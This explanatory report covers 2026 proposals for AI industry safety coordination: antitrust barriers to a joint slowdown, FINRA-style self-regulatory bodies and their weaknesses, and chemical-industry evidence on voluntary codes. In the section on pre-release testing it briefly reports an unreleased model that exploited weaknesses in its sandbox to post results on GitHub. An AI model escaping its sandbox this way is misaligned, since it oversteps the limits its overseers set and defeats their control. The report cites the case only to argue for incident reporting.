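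Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help prove an illegal agreement. Companies need firm commitments, ways to check on each other, and consequences for cheating, just as a successful price-fixing cartel does. A court might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not the companies' customers, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

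On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly said they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down on its own.

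*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case rests almost entirely on public statements and that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument succeeds, companies will be less willing to ask about the law in public.

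Agreeing that slower progress would be good is not the same as promising to slow down. OpenAI's policy chief may have given the plaintiffs more useful evidence when he confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but a court would need to know what the three companies had agreed to do.

### Could engineers adopt the rule instead?

Professional bodies for doctors, lawyers and engineers often restrict what their members may do. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a similar body could forbid its members from building unsafe AI. An agreement among companies not to make certain products would normally be illegal per se, but the Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional standards.

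The paper gives three conditions for this more favourable treatment: a professional body must issue the standard, the standard must not directly affect prices or output, and it must try to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire. Customers who can't judge an AI system's safety are in a similar position.

The paper claims only that the argument for using the rule of reason is plausible, not that it would clearly win in court or that the ethics code would survive if a court applied the rule of reason.

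The output condition looks hardest to meet. A ban on falsifying safety tests would affect output only indirectly, but a ban on training models above a certain size would look like a production limit. AI engineers also have no established body comparable to the American Bar Association. If the leading AI companies created and controlled one, a court might reasonably treat its code as an agreement between the companies.

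### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy would be for the antitrust agencies to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they consider acceptable, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked for explicit safe harbours for AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that much of the harm from legal uncertainty is hard to see, because companies quietly narrow or abandon projects that nobody ever challenges.

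Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, but this often takes months. Neither its approval nor general guidance would stop customers or states from suing. But Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

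A statutory exemption would offer more protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce them. The risks include weapons, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay but wouldn't need its approval. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.

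Just Security's article, whose contributors gave the sponsors input on the bill, argues that these safeguards make abuse very unlikely, which seems too confident. The bill's protection for information sharing expressly excludes boycotts, but its protection for joint limits on AI does not. The bill also doesn't confine those limits to the companies' own models. Companies might therefore claim protection for an agreement to hold back an uncertified competitor. The notices would be secret, so the competitor might not find out in time to object.

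Felstead proposes a narrower exemption, which would extend an existing law on joint research to cover output limits. Companies could restrict output only in response to specific dangers, through a transparent process with a time limit and outside review.

The president could act before Congress does by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" between companies and gives participants an antitrust defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests using one to set up an early version of a supervised industry authority while Congress works on a permanent law. The defence would cover only actions within the agreement, so the government would have to define the agreement's scope carefully.

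### What the authorities have said

US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and did not replace them in 2025. On February 23, 2026, they asked for public comment on new guidance, according to the American Action Forum. The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but it has been much less sympathetic to a general exemption from competition law.

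In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he told his audience this was his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Two days later, another senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

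President Trump's signature on the industry's Joint Commitment that September does not exempt the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave oil companies no immunity. The Joint Commitment carries less legal risk because each company chooses its own controls, but the companies couldn't rely on the president's support if they later used the commitment to agree on a slowdown.

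The European Union has sent mixed signals. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). According to Law360's headline, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI mitigates risk.

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines are fairly lenient toward standards that anyone can help write through a transparent process, that companies are free to ignore, and that outsiders can use on fair terms. A common safety test could meet those conditions much more easily than a binding limit on AI development.

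### The case for strict enforcement

Strict antitrust law protects against a cartel of today's leading companies. An agreement to slow down could let them spend less on competing while keeping their customers, and a demanding safety rule could keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Republican senator Josh Hawley has said that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

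Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many wanted agency guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against other social goals.

This danger exists even when companies are sincere. The steel producer in *Allied Tube* seems to have believed at least some of its safety argument. Executives who sincerely fear powerful AI may also find it easy to believe that their competitors should slow down first.

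Strict enforcement of competition law does not stop companies from cutting safety testing to keep up with each other. This is a good reason for a legislature to set limits, since companies that obey a law don't need to make a private agreement.

Congress could also let a supervised self-regulatory organisation set the limits. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that FINRA can coordinate standards among more than 3,000 competing brokerage firms without antitrust liability because Congress put the arrangement in statute. An AI authority that the companies set up on their own would lack that protection.

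## The plan for an industry standards authority modelled on FINRA

In 2026 several AI companies and parts of the US government considered a self-regulator for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator. The early proposals included a federal supervisor, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is for FINRA. The most recent plan has no such supervisor, according to press reports citing anonymous sources.

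### How FINRA's rules bind brokers

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work there, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by member fees.

The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA.

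To make a rule, FINRA's board approves a draft and files it with the SEC, which normally asks for public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though Thomas notes it rarely edits them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. A firm accused of a violation can settle or ask for a hearing. If it loses, it can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion.

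FINRA is a private body, and a federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that it can't sue to collect its fines. Firms that want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can expel those that don't, and an expelled firm loses the right to deal with the public. A firm that dislikes a rule can object to the draft, vote for industry members of the board and appeal a sanction, but it can't leave FINRA and keep selling shares to the public.

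### The proposals of June and July 2026

In April, Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance.

OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary of the same name, the proposal called for a "reverse federalism", in which federal law would take over rules that states had passed or were considering, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI also wanted to build on the expertise of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day.

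Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modelled on FINRA. The industry would fund FARO, and a federal agency, possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department, would oversee it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives.

FARO would start by overseeing companies' procedures. Each frontier developer would publish its own safety framework, and professional auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had complied. Once FARO had adopted technical standards and benchmarks, auditors could begin checking the models against them.

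Google's conditions for the audits would limit what they reveal. Auditors would get a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before a report became final, and only FARO would receive the final report. An auditor who sees only standard documents may miss a problem that nobody wrote down. There are good reasons to keep descriptions of security holes secret, but the public would have to trust FARO to act on what it learned. Walker (2026) also described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's June 25 introduction to the paper, whereas FINRA's examinations are compulsory.

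Meanwhile the government was improvising. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which led the company to disable them temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request. Both companies considered the demands excessive and also complained that there was no established procedure for getting a model released.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal for such a body on July 14. Frontier developers would at first voluntarily submit models about 30 days before release to be tested for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Independent experts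 would hold most of the board seats, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating the technology, saw merit in it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory testing, as well as independent audits of compliance. The roadmap matters because Hassabis's trigger for mandatory testing is vague, so a company opposed to it could always argue that the tests were not yet robust enough.

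Within days, Bloomberg reported on a similar plan inside the government. Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cites anonymous officials and others who said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its safety standards. Banks had an interest because AI systems that are good at hacking threaten them too. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would use, or what the SEC's role would be.

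### Why the plan lost its supervisor

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but that the draft did not win enough support within the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese financial journalist 李, adds that public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped stall the order. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Both accounts rely on anonymously sourced reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

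Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most details of the planned body are not yet on the record.

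Those details come mainly from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not announced a launch by early December.

The government's arrangements since then have not filled the gap. On September 29, Trump signed the industry's voluntary Joint Commitment and planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October he named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Without a new law, the force couldn't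 make the authority's rules binding the way the SEC does for FINRA.

### What the authority would do

The working group has discussed several people for its leadership, including two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 says the group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

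**Testing before release** is the least settled of the planned functions. The authority would support tests by third parties, but the working group has not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. Setting a standard for a biology test is much cheaper than running the test, which requires specialists, computing power and early access to the model. But if a developer and its tester disagreed, an authority with its own laboratory could repeat the test instead of having to judge the dispute from documents.

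An authority that tested models only just before public release would catch some dangerous behaviour too late. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed test environment without general internet access. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox to post the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused its use of the model and developed new safeguards, according to Kahn.

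**Incident reporting** would give developers common rules for disclosing safety and security failures. Those rules would have to define what counts as an incident. One company might count the sandbox escape as serious because the model deliberately got around a restriction, while another might leave it out because the model was unreleased and nobody outside the company was hurt. If each company used its own definition, the most candid one would appear to have the worst record. The rules would also need to set a reporting deadline and specify who receives the reports, but press accounts of the plan mention neither.

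**Accreditation of auditors** would address a gap in the Joint Commitment, which requires each signatory to hire an auditor but doesn't set the auditor's qualifications. The authority would set qualifications for both auditors and the people who test models, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. Writing these standards could be its most useful early task, since an auditor can judge a company more consistently against a specific requirement than against a promise to test "responsibly". But the companies that pay the auditors would also control the body that could disqualify them, so an auditor might hesitate to judge those companies harshly.

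The authority would **decide who counts as a frontier developer** by setting benchmarks to identify the models that need assessment. At first, the standards would probably leave out Meta and many other developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough, but Meta could still refuse because no law would require it to take part.

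Google and Thomas would both start with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. With 35 trillion tokens it would need 1.05 × 10²⁶ and be covered, though it would hardly be more dangerous. A smaller model trained on the outputs of a stronger one might be more dangerous than either and still fall well below the threshold. That's why both proposals would eventually replace the threshold with a test of capabilities.

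Google and Thomas disagree about who should develop the new test. Google would let either FARO or NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, do it. Thomas gives the job to the supervisor, because companies already inside the organisation would have a commercial interest in where the threshold is set. His arrangement seems better, since founding members could choose a low threshold that burdens a start-up with expensive tests, or a high one that exempts their own cheaper models.

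**The overlap with CAISI** is also unresolved. CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up, and some want the new authority to add its own tests. CAISI has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Still, a private authority would have trouble replacing CAISI completely, because tests for biological or nuclear weapons may depend on classified information, and a private body can't give its staff security clearances without the government's help.

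### What is lost without the SEC

According to the reports, the companies modelled the authority on FINRA, but it resembles FINRA much less than that suggests.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned authority | Effect of having no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law | Terms undecided, with no law requiring it | A company can stay out, or leave before a test it expects to fail |
| Rules | Need SEC approval, and the SEC can change them | Written without government oversight | No public official can reject a weak rule or demand a missing one |
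| Funding | Fees that members must pay | Not announced | A large contributor could threaten to withdraw |
| Examinations | Staff can demand records and testimony | Third-party tests and accredited auditors | Access depends on what each company agrees to |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out | Expulsion would not stop a company from selling its models |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and federal court | Not set out | A developer with a complaint might have to bring its own lawsuit |

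The most important difference from FINRA is that membership would be voluntary. Suppose the authority tells a member to delay a model for two months while it fixes a safeguard, and the company expects the delay to cost $500 million in sales. A brokerage firm in that position would have to obey FINRA or win an appeal, but the AI company could leave the authority and release the model, though it would get some bad publicity. The authority would probably expect this and might avoid asking for the delay.

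Private contracts could replace some of what is missing. Each founding company could put down a large deposit that it would forfeit if it broke the rules. The contracts would not bind competitors that didn't sign, however, and a promise to withhold products could also create antitrust problems.

A weak authority could still produce a better test or a common form for reporting incidents, and a future law could adopt either. But the founders would have little reason to start with the rules they found most inconvenient. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that creating such organisations may not solve the governance problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set them up to respond to public concern.

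### Thomas's supervised alternative

Thomas wants Congress to create a full equivalent of FINRA for AI. US frontier developers would have to join, and the body's rules would have the force of law. He thinks the SEC would be the wrong supervisor because, although it knows a lot about self-regulatory bodies, it lacks the technical expertise to judge a model's cyber or biological risks. He would instead build a new supervisor within the Commerce Department from the part of CAISI that tests models.

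Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three seats. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so no developer would have a permanent seat. The governors would approve rules and decide disputes, but technical staff would write the rules and a separate enforcement staff would check compliance.

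Every rule would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. This addresses a weakness in voluntary schemes, where an industry may write just enough rules to satisfy its critics and then stop. The companies would know that if they did nothing about, say, the theft of model weights, the supervisor would write the rule without them.

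Enforcement would work in a similar way. SRO staff would examine a developer's data selection, training and monitoring, and every model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models used only by the developer's own staff. In less serious cases, the SRO could order extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor could impose large fines or suspend a model already in use. It could also act against a company directly, or penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules.

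A compulsory charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the charge on to their customers. If those customers spend $200 billion a year, a 0.1% charge would raise $200 million. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay, so half the money would employ 100 engineers and the rest could pay for computing and other staff. A developer could reduce its contribution only by using less computing power. If five developers instead funded the SRO equally through voluntary dues, any of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its budget.

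Thomas also proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to approve important tests. They would sit on a joint committee that could communicate directly with the board. An officer under pressure to approve a dangerous model could then turn to a professional body outside the company, and could lose their own licence for approving it.

### Could companies or politicians capture it?

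The usual objection to an SRO is that its members will capture it, meaning they will control the rules that are supposed to restrain them. In November 2026 FINRA was asking the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, which gives critics a new example (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). The public majority dates from 1996, when the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its own market properly.

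On FINRA's current board, a united group of industry governors needs two public governors to win a vote, but it would need none if industry held a majority. FINRA can't make that change without the SEC's approval, which is some protection, though the SEC may well approve it. The founders of an unsupervised AI authority could change its board rules without anyone's approval.

Thomas relies on independent governors to prevent capture, but his method of choosing them gives companies a lot of influence. A new governor would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independent ones. On a board with ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate. The supervisor could veto the board's choice but could not appoint someone the industry governors had rejected. Thomas wants governors whom the companies respect, but over several years this process could produce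 a board of independent experts who had never seriously annoyed a frontier developer. Letting the supervisor fill seats that stayed empty too long would help, though it would give politicians more control.

That is a drawback because Thomas also wants to protect the board from politicians. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power. Under his plan, only the SRO's board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. This would help the board resist a supervisor with a political agenda, while the supervisor could still push back if the board grew too close to industry. Neither protection would work if the president and the companies wanted the same weak rule.

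### FINRA's own record

Some critics think FINRA is a poor model even with the SEC overseeing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of investors. Its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them from time to time than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, but the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought qualified, according to Kahn. SLCG works for lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its count on public records.

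Small fines would work even less well on AI companies. A $5 million fine is 0.025% of the budget of a developer that spends $20 billion a year. Delaying a release would hurt much more, and the supervisor Thomas proposes could suspend a model. He also expects companies to demand enforcement against one another, because each rule costs some developers more than others. This may work when only one company breaks a rule, but if all of them find a safety test too expensive, none has much reason to complain that the others skip it.

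Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws the stricter lesson from finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. These criticisms apply most strongly to an unsupervised authority. Thomas accepts that a government agency must have the final say, so he and Steele disagree mainly about how much work to leave to the private body.

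### Developers without a vote

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The same worry applies to open-weight developers, whose free or cheap models compete directly with the products of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

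Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the SRO, set the rules for open-weight models, so that companies selling closed models couldn't write the rules for their free competitors. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. A company offering one of these models to customers would have to certify that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

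This protects open-weight developers from their rivals but still gives them little say. Thomas's system also can't control everyone who downloads a model. A cloud provider can refuse to host an unregistered model, but someone with enough hardware can run it at home and remove its safeguards. Thomas accepts that his system would cover businesses much better than individuals.

Foreign developers would have to meet the standards to sell in the United States but would get no vote on them. Thomas argues that foreigners could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for American AI. In the long run, he and Google both want countries to recognise one another's tests. Kahn points out that even such an agreement would not cover models that a government builds for its own military.

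Google would also limit the harms FARO covers, reserving it for serious national-security and public-safety risks and leaving chatbots and other everyday uses mainly to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this lets the company help decide which harms deserve special attention. A narrow remit makes sense for an organisation that has to test for bioweapons, but lawmakers shouldn't assume that creating it deals with AI's other problems.

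### The constitutional limit on private power

Giving the SRO real power creates a legal problem that the voluntary authority doesn't have. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve or change them.

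Courts still disagree about how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that let a private authority regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court ruled against the authority's enforcement powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals court to reconsider.

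FINRA has faced the same challenge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. This limit would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, a review that takes months would come too late, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A private body might not be allowed to force a company out of business on its own, so the supervisor would need emergency powers.

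Thomas designed his proposal with the doctrine in mind. The supervisor must approve every rule, and can edit and enforce the rules itself. To stop the supervisor from taking over the SRO's work, he would confine its edits to specified subjects, require it to give reasons for them, and let courts settle disputes. These limits must be drawn carefully, because the more they restrict the supervisor, the easier it becomes to argue that a private body is exercising public power.

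Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) contains the abstract of a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas on whether a FINRA for AI could survive such a challenge. He thinks existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging the companies' safeguards. That explains why a government might want private help, but it also makes the constitutional problem harder, because an agency that can't evaluate a safety test may approve whatever the industry proposes, even if it has the legal power to reject it.

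### The case for a direct regulator

Amodei's proposed agency would avoid most of these problems, since a government agency can exercise its powers without going through a private body. It could block a dangerous model immediately, and companies would not vote on its board.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency every advantage he wants for an SRO. The agency could charge the industry fees, pay high salaries, hire technical experts and make rules quickly. He doubts that Congress would do this. Congress has let some financial regulators pay more than the normal civil-service scale, but nowhere near $1 million a year for an engineer. It has repeatedly used SROs where it wanted industry expertise and speed, including in futures trading and electricity.

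A direct regulator can also end up depending on the companies it regulates. The FAA lets employees of manufacturers such as Boeing carry out much of its certification work because they know the aircraft best. An AI agency with too few experts would probably have to rely on developers' employees in a similar way. Thomas's SRO would at least employ many of those experts itself and pay them with funds that no single developer controlled.

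The choice depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator that misses a broker's misconduct can often order compensation afterwards, which would be impossible for the victims of a pandemic. If a model might cause that kind of harm, a public agency should be able to stop its release, whoever runs the tests. Thomas's design could be adapted to let the supervisor block a model before release as well as suspend it afterwards.

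Both versions need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, until one passes, the government make federal contracts conditional on meeting standards that an early version of the SRO has written and CAISI has approved. That would give developers that sell to the government a reason to comply, but a company with enough private customers could still refuse.

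## What makes companies follow a voluntary standard

A company that has adopted a safety standard can still skip the expensive parts. If no law forbids this, someone else has to penalize the company for it. An auditor can withhold a certificate, a customer can buy elsewhere, and an insurer can charge more. Competitors can embarrass its chief executive in private, and researchers can publish a score that embarrasses the company publicly. AI companies have faced such pressure for only a few years, but chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies have faced it for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

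### Certification

A developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses an outside certifier and pays for the audit. The auditors examine documents, interview staff and look for evidence that the company follows its own procedures. If they find a serious gap, they can withhold the certificate until the company fixes it. The company may lose a sale to a customer who wanted the certificate, but it can keep releasing models in the meantime.

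The certificate shows that the company has a working management system for AI risks, not that any particular model is safe. The company also decides which activities that system covers. It could include the team behind its business chatbot and leave out the researchers who train its next model, so a careful buyer also has to check what the certificate covers.

A certifier that turns down too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation, in which another body checks the certifiers, limits this leniency, but accredited certifiers still depend on fees from the companies they judge. Some AI certificates have been issued without accreditation. Gupta (2024) noted in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* that some auditing organisations certified companies against their own criteria, and suggested that governments run an accreditation scheme.

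### What outside audits changed in the chemical industry

The chemical industry ran a safety code for about fifteen years without compulsory outside audits and then added them, which makes it an unusually good test of whether such audits matter. The Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced the code, Responsible Care, in 1989, as the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry was falling from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the code set no emission limits. It called for continuing reductions in waste, for example, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

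King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms, with 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. In two of the statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that membership didn't help.

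The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members reduced theirs faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have influenced non-members instead of members, by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that plants owned by members of Responsible Care released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Firms choose whether to join, so a simple comparison could mistake pollution that members would have caused anyway for an effect of the programme. To avoid this, they predicted membership from other facts, such as whether a firm had belonged to the industry association before Responsible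 Care existed. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect of membership was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline.

A safety programme could make pollution worse by hiding it. King and Lenox describe membership as a potential "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to put pressure on careless firms when careful and careless firms are all members.

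The association intended outside audits to solve this. It announced them in 2002, launched the system in 2005 and gave every member until the end of 2007 to complete one, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Accredited firms audited headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

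The audits made little measurable difference. The published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Either study could have missed a small effect. Companies may also have had less left to improve, since by 2002 US law covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

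But the most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a management system, and a company can have an excellent one without a low emissions target. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the same weakness.

### Where a management code did help

Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents, even before the outside audits. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. By its main method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3% from an implied baseline of about 4.3. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about 15% of the same baseline.

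The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of more than four. The main method also gives a larger reduction for accidents involving production processes or breaches of the code (5.75 per 100 plants) than for accidents of all kinds, which is hard to explain because the second group includes the first. Even the smaller estimated reduction would save the industry $180 million a year.

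The same code could reduce accidents but not pollution because managers already want to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A code that spreads knowledge can therefore help managers prevent accidents, but to cut emissions they also need someone to give them a reason to act.

An AI developer loses customers if its agent deletes their files, so it will probably welcome a shared method for preventing that. It has much less commercial reason to spend heavily on stopping a stranger from using its model to make a weapon.

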